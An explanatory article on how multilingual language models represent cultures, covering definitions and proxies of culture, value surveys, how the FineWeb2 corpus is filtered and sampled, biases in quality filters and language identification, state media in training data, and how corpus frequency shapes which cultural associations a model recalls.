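# Cultural Diversity and Cultural Awareness in Multilingual Language Models and Their Training Data

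## What culture means for a language model, and how such a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after learning statistical patterns from an enormous collection of writing, called its corpus. The most widely used models work in dozens of languages, and people ask them about food, family and manners as well as mathematics and code. Corpora hold far more writing from some languages and places than from others, so researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, study what models know about different cultures and whose values their answers resemble. The subject has grown quickly. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, reports that a March 2026 search of the field's main archive for "culture" or "cultural" found over 700 papers from the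 previous two years.

Suppose someone asks a model in English how much money to give at a colleague's wedding and whether there is anything to avoid. People use English in so many countries that the language barely narrows the answer. Even if the user adds that the wedding is in Singapore, the answer still depends on the couple's culture, which the user may never mention. Komaran and Loh (2000), in *Gift-Giving by Different Ethnic Groups in Singapore*, compared gifts among the country's Chinese, Malays and Indians. Indians cared the most about numbers. They considered odd numbers lucky and would end a cash gift in 5. Malays attached no special meaning to numbers but were the most consistent in avoiding alcohol and other things that Islam forbids. Among the Chinese, the old aversion to 4, which sounds like "die" in Mandarin, seemed to be fading. Guests also adapted to the couple's customs,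 and some Indians who disliked the number 8 would still choose it for a Chinese couple.

Customs also cross borders. Cultural Atlas, in *Malaysian Culture*, advises giving gifts to Malaysian Chinese people in even numbers, but never four of anything. Bridestory, a wedding trade site, likewise advises guests at Chinese weddings to avoid amounts such as $130 and $150, as well as the digit 4, which Komaran and Loh had thought was a fading concern. The amount also depends on the kind of party. Singapore Women's Weekly, in *The 2021 Guide To Giving Money At Weddings In Singapore*, gives $30 to $50 as the minimum for a Malay wedding, because the meal is usually a buffet and guests need not cover the price of a seat. Language, country and culture therefore do not always match, even in a small request, and a good answer might begin with a question about whose wedding it is.

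### Knowledge, norms and values

Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a group's food, festivals, history, institutions and daily life, such as what the number 4 sounds like in Mandarin. Cultural norms are a group's shared expectations about how to behave in a given situation, such as that a banquet guest will cover the cost of their seat. Cultural values are what members of a group consider right, important or desirable. How far a couple should defer to their parents' customs is a question of values. People within one community will disagree about such questions, so researchers usually record values as a spread of opinions.

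A model can do well on one cultural capability and badly on another. Chakraborty and colleagues list nine such capabilities in the literature, including recalling facts about a culture, behaving in line with its values, and predicting how its members answer a survey. Of the papers that proposed an improvement to a system, 82 percent addressed a single capability, and Chakraborty and colleagues caution that progress on one does not automatically carry over to the rest. A claim that a model has become "more cultural" needs to specify which capability improved.

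Cultural alignment is the measured agreement between a model's answers and the values or norms of a named population. Cultural awareness is broader, and means the ability to recognise when culture matters to a request and to respond with suitable knowledge, norms and style. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024) emphasise recognition. Detecting hate speech depends on culture, because norms about offence vary, whereas mathematical reasoning does not, and a model has to tell such cases apart before it can apply its cultural knowledge. A model that had memorised every custom in the Singapore study would still answer the wedding guest badly if it assumed that all weddings are alike. Pawar and colleagues found that most work had built data for particular contexts and that few researchers had tested whether models detect the context unaided.

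These definitions reflect an older disagreement about what culture is. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, defines it as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. In his account, people acquire their basic values from their parents before about the age of ten, as their parents did, so national values take generations to change. Anthropologists mostly see culture as less settled, something people enact, interpret and dispute in particular situations. If Hofstede is right, national averages are durable enough to be useful for a model to learn. The anthropologists' view implies that such averages leave out much of what matters. The Singapore findings give some support to both views, since religious prohibitions held firm while number customs shifted and guests improvised across groups.

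### Four ways of framing culture

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the anthropologists' view of culture to examine 20 handpicked benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. They sort the benchmarks by whether each treats culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) later applied the same categories to training data in *The Culture Funnel*, and the requests in the table come from the examples they tagged.

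| Framing | What counts as culture | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall or identify | Explain the importance of the Baisakh Purnima festival and of visiting Lumbini |
| Preference | Shared moral, social or political attitudes | A user who regrets Britain's vote to leave the European Union asks for the model's opinion |
| Dynamics | Behaviour and meaning that depend on the situation and the people in it | A shy traveller asks how to approach people in the United States |
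| Bias | Stereotypes about groups | Two women with ethnically distinctive names arrive at a courthouse; which one abstains from drugs? |

The courthouse question gives no information about either woman's habits, so a model that picks one of them has relied on a stereotype. AlKhamissi and colleagues added this category specifically to test language models. They found that most prominent benchmarks mainly test knowledge and preference, which are easier to score than behavior in a live situation.

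The boundaries between the four are unclear. AlKhamissi and colleagues place NormAd, a collection of everyday etiquette scenarios from 75 countries, under preference, while Sahu and colleagues use it as a typical example of dynamics. Sahu and colleagues also had three people label the same samples and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean for the cultural labels, but reached 0.90 in English and 0.94 in traditional Chinese for the place a text was about. People can usually tell where a text is set, but they often disagree about whether its content is cultural and in what way, so any count of "cultural" data is also uncertain.

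### Proxies and what they hide

Researchers cannot measure culture directly, so to compare thousands of texts or survey answers, they label each one with a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as language, country or religion. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes demographic proxies, which identify a group of people by ethnicity, age, region and the like, from semantic proxies, which identify a subject such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. Most studies combine the two. For example, research on one country's festivals uses a demographic proxy (the country) and a semantic one (festivals).

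Researchers use country and language as proxies for culture largely because they are convenient. Nearly every survey records a respondent's country, and software can guess a web page's language instantly. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 percent used nationality as a proxy. In 37 percent of the papers, the researchers conceded that their proxy represented culture poorly or was too coarse, and in 28 percent they specifically mentioned variation within groups.

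The clearest flaw of a country label is that it hides minorities. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues criticise SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, even though Singapore alone has the three gift traditions described above. Broad labels can also overlook diasporas. Another benchmark, LLM-GLOBE, treats Arabic as the marker of "Middle Eastern culture", which misclassifies an Arabic speaker who grew up in France. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still describe culture partly by nation, but alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

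Language is also an imperfect proxy for culture. Many countries share English, Spanish or Arabic, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a language label usually refers to the standard variety and leaves out dialects. The language of a text may also have little to do with its subject. Under the annotation guidelines in *ExCAM* (2026), annotators may link a text about ramen to Japan even if it doesn't name the country, but they may not infer a culture from the text's language alone. Most benchmarks also miss cultural change over time because they are fixed lists of facts. If a test was written when Chinese guests in Singapore strictly avoided the number 4, a model would lose points for describing a later, more relaxed custom.

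Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic problem with extracting culture from text. Someone in the American Midwest who writes "pop" for a fizzy drink gives evidence of how Midwesterners speak, whereas someone who writes "Midwesterners say pop" reports a belief about them, which may be accurate, outdated or a caricature. Projects that search the web for statements about what a group does or believes mostly collect reports like the second, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that this method can yield only stereotypes. Their conclusion seems too strong for language models in general, because a large corpus also contains recipes, quarrels and wedding speeches in which people take part in their culture. It applies more strongly to groups whose members write less than others write about them.

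Proxies still have some value despite these faults. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats them as showing part of a culture, which is a reasonable way to read most of the available evidence, as long as researchers state which proxy each result relies on.

### The World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions

Much research on the values of language models relies on two sources of human answers. One is the World Values Survey, which asks about topics such as trust, national identity, religion, democracy, immigration and gender equality. It has reached more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. Its eighth round of interviews began in January 2024. The survey aims to represent everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their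 nationality, citizenship or language. In the fifth round, the minimum sample in most countries was 1,200 people, according to the IHSN survey catalogue.

A sample of that size describes a country better than the communities inside it. In a simple random sample of 1,200, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population contributes about 60 people. The margin of error on an evenly split question is then about 13 percentage points for the group, against 3 for the country. In South Korea, interviewers left out Jeju Island because it held less than 1 percent of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. But in South Africa, the organisers interviewed roughly three times the usual number of people to better represent the country's diversity, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*.

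Hofstede's dimensions come from a much narrower population. In the 1970s Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires in which employees of the computer company IBM, in 40 countries, had responded to statements about values. The answers made little sense when Hofstede compared individuals, but clear patterns appeared in the averages for whole countries. The current version scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

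- power distance, which concerns how a society handles inequality
- uncertainty avoidance, the level of stress about an unknown future
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity, which concerns the division of emotional roles between men and women
- long-term versus short-term orientation
- indulgence versus restraint

The first four dimensions came from the IBM data, and Hofstede later added the last two with other scholars, according to Social Science Space. Hofstede warns against applying the scores to individuals. Two survey answers that rise together across national averages may be unrelated, or even move in opposite directions, among people within one country. A model that inferred one Singaporean's wishes from Singapore's scores would make this error.

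### How a model learns

Before training begins, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is often a single token, while a word from a language with little digital text may break into several pieces. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learns to predict each token of the corpus from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss

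L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "At a Chinese wedding, avoid the number 4." If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.8 it adds only 0.22. The sum runs over every token in the corpus, so a custom that millions of pages describe pulls on the weights far more often than one that appears on fifty. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a bride's account of her own wedding from a tourist guide's summary of it.

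A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Given the wedding question, it might produce three more questions of the kind found on an advice forum. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which means all the stages after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the model learns to produce answers more like the preferred ones. These judgments reflect the judges' own ideas of politeness and good sense. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, takes its judgments from an AI model, while PRISM takes them from a multilingual group of people. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems in steps, mostly in mathematics, code and science, where a program can often check the result.

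A multilingual model uses one set of weights for every language. A custom that appeared only in Malay training text might therefore inform an answer in English, and the much larger amount of English text might shape an answer in Malay. Adding languages brings in writing by people whom an English corpus barely represents, so there is good reason to expect some cultural benefit. But a model could also learn to write flawless Malay and use it to explain American customs, such as gift registries. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether learning more languages makes a model more culturally aware.

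## How a multilingual training corpus is built and whose text it keeps

A model can learn a custom from the people who practise it only if some of their writing is in its training corpus. Most of a modern corpus comes from the web, and developers discard much of what they collect before training begins. A good example is FineWeb2, an open corpus for languages other than English, for which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) published their code and tested each step. The corpus holds 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. The amounts are very unequal, with about 700 million documents in Russian and 1.2 million in Swahili.

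A woman in Casablanca might write a blog post about what guests should bring to a wedding, using Moroccan Arabic, the everyday spoken variety, with some French mixed in. Her post can influence a model only if it gets through crawling, language identification, deduplication, quality filtering and sampling.

### Crawling and language identification

The pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly saves copies of public web pages and lets anyone download them. FineWeb2 draws on 96 of these snapshots, from summer 2013 to April 2024. The crawler cannot reach private chats or anything that exists only on paper, and site owners can opt out of being crawled. Software then drops addresses on a list of adult sites and extracts the main text of each remaining page. About 40 percent of the documents were classified as English and went into a separate corpus, so FineWeb2 starts from the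 rest.

Next, language identification software labels each document with a language. Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which recognises languages by short sequences of letters and has about 1,880 labels. The identifier used for several earlier corpora has 176. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and when a page is in a language without a label, the software either discards it or labels it as another language.

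GlotLID also gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and FineWeb2 drops documents that score below a cutoff. Earlier corpora used one cutoff for every language. Because identifiers are less confident about languages with close relatives, Penedo and colleagues calculate it separately for each one:

cutoff = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of all documents with that label. For Standard Arabic, the cutoff is 0.88. If GlotLID labels the Casablanca post as Standard Arabic with a score of 0.95, the post passes the filter with the wrong label. If the French phrases lower the score to 0.8, the filter removes the post.

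The formula sets the cutoff for Swahili at its minimum of 0.3, and even that removes 64 percent of the documents with that label. A small model trained on the remaining documents scored 10.9 percent on a set of Swahili tests, compared with 8.8 percent for one trained without a cutoff. The gain suggests that much of the removed text was noise or not Swahili, but it doesn't show how much genuine Swahili was also removed.

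Rare languages have a further problem, which is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a language accounts for one web document in 100,000 and that the identifier finds 95 percent of those documents (its recall). Suppose also that it wrongly gives the same label to only one in 10,000 of all other documents (its false positive rate). Precision, the share of documents with the label that really are in the language, is then

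precision = (x · recall) / (x · recall + (1 − x) · false positive rate) ≈ 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%,

where x is the language's true share of the web. More than nine in ten documents in that language's collection would be in some other language, although the identifier hardly ever makes this mistake on any given page.

A similar error affected Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. Language identification labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, nearly as much as the finished corpus has for Mandarin Chinese, but most of it was English and German. A check for common Dagbani words should have caught the error but removed very little, because Penedo and colleagues had taken the words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors paste in English articles to translate later. With a cleaner word list, the same check removed more than 99 percent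 of the text.

Penedo and colleagues then looked for similar contamination in other languages. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10 percent of the documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others. They removed such documents from these languages' collections, unless the web address indicated the language, as "naija" does for Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers of three languages audited random samples from before and after the removal.

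| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki, from northern Iran | 2% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 2% | 4% | 89% |

The repair worked for Bavarian but barely helped Moroccan Arabic, which is poorly represented in GlotLID's training data. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the audit's 4 percent holds for all of them, fewer than 100,000 are actually in Moroccan Arabic, and a developer who gave this collection extra weight would mostly be adding text that isn't.

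Writing that mixes languages may also be lost, because FineWeb2 assigns each document one main language. Penedo and colleagues did not measure this loss. A post that is half English could even be left out of both corpora, if it scores too low for the English one and GlotLID then labels it as English, which FineWeb2 excludes. People in cities such as Casablanca and Singapore mix languages in ordinary conversation, so any loss probably affects informal writing about daily life more than official prose.

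For most of the smaller languages, the surviving text has little to do with daily life. In 1,320 of the 1,868 collections, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. One reason is that little else exists online in many of these languages. Another is that the Bible is often the only clean text available for training a language identifier, which then recognises scripture more easily than everyday writing. A model can learn vocabulary and grammar from a Bible translation, but almost nothing about how the language's speakers marry, cook or address their elders.

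### Identification errors on ordinary web text

Language identifiers look more accurate than they are because developers usually test them on clean, professionally translated sentences. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from web pages. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language researchers, marked which lines of each page were in a language they knew well. The dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

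The researchers ran eight language identifiers on CommonLID and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. GlotLID averaged 94.2 on FLORES+, a standard set of translated sentences, but only 60.4 on CommonLID. Part of the gap arises because GlotLID has no labels for some of the tested languages. On the languages it does cover, GlotLID scored 96.5 on FLORES+ and 68.6 on CommonLID. None of the eight identifiers reached 80 on CommonLID, even when scored only on the languages they cover.

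Many of the errors involve text that hardly looks like prose. GlotLID labelled a list of football tags as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and a Chinese reference to a report on a national park as Hebrew. It also labelled an Uzbek line about birthday text messages, which contained some Russian, as Hausa. Names, lists and fragments are common on the web, and when they are wrongly added to a small language's collection, they can outnumber its real text.

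These scores probably still overstate how well the identifiers handle the smallest languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing identifiers and an earlier corpus to find pages for the volunteers, so a language that no software recognised could hardly enter the test. Some volunteers ran out of pages in their language. Under the guidelines, volunteers were also supposed to label a line of mixed languages with its dominant language, so the test, like FineWeb2, treats mixing as a complication.

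People don't always agree on the right label either. Of about 67,600 lines that more than one person labelled, 2,137 received conflicting labels, and over half of these conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic. Speakers move gradually between standard Arabic and their local variety, so no identifier could give the Casablanca post a label that everyone would accept.

In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model from 2025, scored lower than the simpler GlotLID. The gap was small on 76 widely supported languages, where GPT-5 had an F1 score of 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5, but on African languages GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. The comparison favours GlotLID, because much of the African-language test data consists of Bible text, on which GlotLID had been trained. However, running a large model over billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

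### Deduplication and quality filtering

Websites copy from each other constantly, and training on the same text many times wastes computation. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues use a method called MinHash. It turns the five-word sequences in each document into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in any group. For two documents that share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability of a match is

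1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that two documents with similarity s are flagged as duplicates is about 77 percent when s is 0.75 and only 5 percent when s is 0.5. The pipeline keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates. If 300 travel sites have copied the same paragraph on Moroccan weddings, the corpus keeps it once, which should increase the relative share of text by a woman who wrote her own description.

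FineWeb2 then filters documents for quality. Each must have at least 50 words, including at least two of the language's most common words. Other rules limit repeated phrases, very long or short words, and lines that end without punctuation. Sensible limits differ between languages, since words are shorter in Chinese than in German. Penedo and colleagues therefore calculate many of the limits from each language's Wikipedia or, for languages without one, from the data used to train GlotLID. In trials on nine languages, each of the three main groups of rules removed between 26 and 47 percent of the data on average.

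Such rules catch menus, spam and gibberish, but they can also catch genuine writing that is laid out differently from an encyclopedia article, such as a wedding song that repeats its refrain or a recipe whose ingredients seldom end in full stops. It is unknown how much of this writing FineWeb2 lost, because the researchers judged each step by its effect on small models. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data had gone through the step, then tested them on reading comprehension, general knowledge, common sense and language understanding. Quality filtering raised the combined score in French from 18.0 to 21.9, and scores rose in every other language tested. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select tests for cultural alignment, so a filter could raise these scores while removing most descriptions of local customs.

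A final adjustment partly reverses the deduplication. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each document originally had, and they repeat some documents in the finished corpus according to that number. If the quality rules removed few of the documents with a given number of copies, the remaining ones appear up to ten times, but if the rules removed more than average, the remaining ones appear once. In French and most other languages they checked, the rules removed the largest shares of documents with no copies and of those with the most. A post that nobody reprinted would therefore appear once, while a moderately popular article could appear ten times. This repetition improved test scores, but it favours text that other sites copied.

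### Whose writing older filters favoured

Some developers have used a different kind of quality filter, a classifier that learns to tell "good" text from ordinary web text. OpenAI used one for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it would select. They used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and compared the scores with census data on the area around each school.

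Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score (from 0 to 100 percent) was only one percentage point higher where home values were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. All the demographic factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The subject of an article mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, so a student's account of a family meal was at a disadvantage on both subject and style, wherever the school was.

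Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores had little to do with quality in any usual sense. Reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores. In essays from an English proficiency exam, the assigned topic predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did. The filter had mainly learned the topics and formality of its good examples.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to other countries, though still only for pages in English. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and worked out where many of the owners lived and what they did. They then ran ten filters from earlier language models on a page from each site. CLD2, a language identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe.

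Some English pages scored low partly because language identifiers wrongly classified product names, personal names and foreign place names as another language. Many of the pages were also multilingual, because the writer switched languages or included a translation of the same text. Pages from Asia still received the lowest scores from every identifier after the researchers allowed for topic and length. An English page written in Taipei for foreign readers, with some Chinese alongside, was more likely to be filtered out of an English corpus than a page written in London.

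Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, and the filters kept personal sites slightly more often than those of organisations, so some expected biases did not appear. Rule-based filtering also treated regions more evenly than CLD2 did. The rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which FineWeb2 adapts, removed 31 percent of East Asian pages and 26 percent of Northern European ones. FineWeb2's rules are therefore less worrying than a classifier like GPT-3's, at least for English. In other languages, setting the rules' limits from Wikipedia could create preferences that an English study would miss.

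### How often each language appears in training

After filtering, developers can change the balance between languages by sampling, which means choosing how often training draws on each one. If n_i is the number of tokens in language i, a common formula for its share of training is

p_i = n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1, each language keeps its natural share. Smaller values move the languages closer to equality, as this example with three languages shows.

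| Share of the corpus | Share of training at a = 0.5 | Share of training at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 57% |
| 9% | 22% | 28% |
| 1% | 7% | 15% |

The shares in the middle column are the square roots of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 (about 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1), each divided by their sum, 1.35. If the model trains on as much text as the corpus contains, training uses every page in the smallest language about seven times, but only 78 percent of the text in the largest. This repetition gives the smallest language more weight but adds no new writers, so if its pages are mostly scripture, the added weight goes mostly to the same scripture.

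Developers have also worried that adding languages makes a model worse at those it already covers, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, 40 percent of them English. The rest came from FineWeb2 and covered 25 to 400 languages, sampled either in their natural proportions or at a setting equivalent to *a* ≈ 0.3.

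With natural proportions, going from 25 to 400 languages had almost no effect. The loss on English text was 2.678 in both cases, and the average score on English benchmarks moved from 50.1 to 49.6 percent, which is within the margin of error. Average loss on the other languages was also stable. With the more equal sampling, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss on languages already in the mixture rose by up to 0.1. An increase of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token roughly 10 percent less probability on average.

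Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from a model's limited capacity and from repeating the noisy text of very small languages too often, not from the number of languages itself. The identification errors in FineWeb2 make this explanation plausible, since the smallest collections are often the most contaminated. The result for natural proportions is less reassuring than it looks, because languages near the bottom of the list of 400 have so little text that adding them could hardly affect the model's performance on the others, and the model may have learned very little about them.

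The same researchers varied the amount of English in a mixture of 30 languages. When they held the total amount of text constant, a smaller model's loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English exceeded about 40 percent, then worsened. When they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English did no harm even at 60 percent of the mixture. Having too little text in other languages therefore seems to matter more than having too much English. All of these results concern prediction and general benchmarks in fairly small models, so they don't show what happens to cultural awareness.

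### Translated pages and state media

A page can pass every filter and still poorly represent the people who speak its language. Suppose a company uses machine translation to publish an American guide to gift registries in forty languages. A language identifier correctly labels the Malay version as Malay, and the page has the length and punctuation of the original. FineWeb2 removes duplicates only within each language, so all forty versions can survive, and it does not check whether a page is a translation. In a language with few original pages, a few such sites could make up a noticeable share of the text.

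State media raise a different concern, because their articles may be original and well written but reflect a government's priorities. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb2 and its English counterpart for the websites of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing copies that recur across snapshots. They sorted the outlets into editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and state-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

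State media make up a small share of pages in large languages (1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese) but a much larger share in several smaller languages.

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
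| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from a controlled outlet. These pages may not all reflect the Chinese government's position, because the 2025 classifications that Li and colleagues use also count the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia, as controlled. For Māori and Nynorsk, independent public broadcasters supply all the state media text, and removing it would probably leave a model with less information about these communities.

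In English, state media make up only 0.19 percent of pages in the latest snapshot. Controlled outlets accounted for 39 percent of these pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Under the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend does not depend on recent relabelling. Around 2016, controlled outlets more than doubled their pages while independent ones held steady. The share has jumped since late 2024 because many independent publishers have blocked web crawlers. This protects their work from unpaid use but leaves the remaining news more heavily weighted towards government-controlled outlets.

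There is some evidence that training on state media changes a model's answers. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, who identified material coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual corpora. When they continued a model's pretraining on this material, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. But this extra training exposed the model to a much higher concentration of state media than an ordinary corpus would, so the result does not establish how much of a model's behaviour in Uyghur or Khmer comes from the state media already in its training data.

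Li and colleagues tested a more direct route, in which a system looks up articles and gives them to the model along with the question. When they asked about territorial disputes and supplied articles from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Articles supplied with a question can therefore move a model's answers towards a government's position, even if the model's developers kept state media out of the training corpus.

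## How frequency and word form decide which cultural facts a model recalls

Even after careful filtering, a corpus mentions some cultures far more often than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts the names of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than the vast majority. Larger countries also tend to get more mentions, so on a geography test a model can often identify the larger of two countries by choosing the name that appears more often in its training data, even if it doesn't know their sizes.

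Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on frequency, though they tested scholarly references and not customs. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the answers against library databases. For the 16 models in the main analysis, they fitted the formula

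quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line version, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22 within the Llama family of models. On those figures, a tenfold larger model would roughly make up for a topic having several hundred times less literature. If customs behave like references, growth in model size should have helped the less documented cultures considerably, without closing the gap.

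### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Such a correlation does not show whether a model gave a particular answer because of particular documents. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method for testing this, called MEMOED, in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. The method requires a searchable corpus, so they used OLMo-7B, a small open model from 2024, and its training corpus, Dolma. They gave the model unfinished English text such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing. A second model picked out the foods and clothes in each continuation, such as miso soup.

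For each item, MEMOED finds the documents that mention both the item and the culture, and decides which of them could have taught the model to connect the two. It first calculates a document signal-to-noise ratio:

d_SNR = log₂(mentions of the culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table applies the rule to four invented documents about miso soup.

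| Mentions of Japan | Mentions of other cultures | Ratio | Does the document count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | log₂(2) = 1 | Yes, if "miso soup" and "Japan" are within 2,048 tokens of each other |
| 4 | 4 | log₂(1) = 0 | Yes, on the same condition |
| 3 | 4 | about −0.42 | Only if they are within two sentences of each other |
| 2 | 5 | about −1.32 | No |

The 2,048-token limit is the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once. The stricter rule for ratios between −1 and 0 allows documents such as a survey of world cuisines with one useful passage on Japan.

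MEMOED next calculates a contribution score for each culture for which the model produced the item. The score is the number of documents that count for the culture and the item, divided by the number of documents that contain the item. If 10,000 documents mention miso soup and 3,000 of them count for Japan, Japan's score is 0.3. MEMOED then converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average. Li and colleagues call a culture's association with the item memorised if its z-score is at least 2.6. When the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, they instead choose the culture with the highest contribution score, as long as that score is above 1/110.

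This threshold works poorly for customs that several cultures share. No z-score among n values can exceed √(n − 1), so if the model produces a dish for only six or seven cultures, none of them can reach 2.6, however strongly the documents favour one. Two cultures with an equally strong claim to a dish can both pass only if the model produced it for at least 16 cultures. In the published results, MEMOED credits biryani to India and treats it as a borrowing when the model names it as a Pakistani neighbour's food, although biryani is an everyday dish in Pakistan too. It also credits the hijab to Iran but not to Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Indonesia.

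By this measure, 46 percent of the 2,370 different food items and 26 percent of the 1,002 clothing items were memorised associations. These percentages count each item once, however often the model produced it. Memorised associations made up a much smaller share of the model's answers in both categories.

| Type of association | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
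| Memorised: the corpus ties the item to this culture | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse: the model produces the item for at least half of all cultures | Chicken, T-shirt | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture: the corpus ties the item to a different culture | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak: the item is a vaguer version of one from the other types | "Robe", from kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |

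Most answers therefore named something that almost anyone might eat or wear, and frequency helps explain why. Nearly all the diffuse clothing items appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. Cross-culture answers also followed frequency, because the model mostly attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures. Li and colleagues found common themes such as fashion, art and weddings in documents that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea together. These themes may be how the model came to connect the garment with both countries. The weak associations showed no clear link with frequency.

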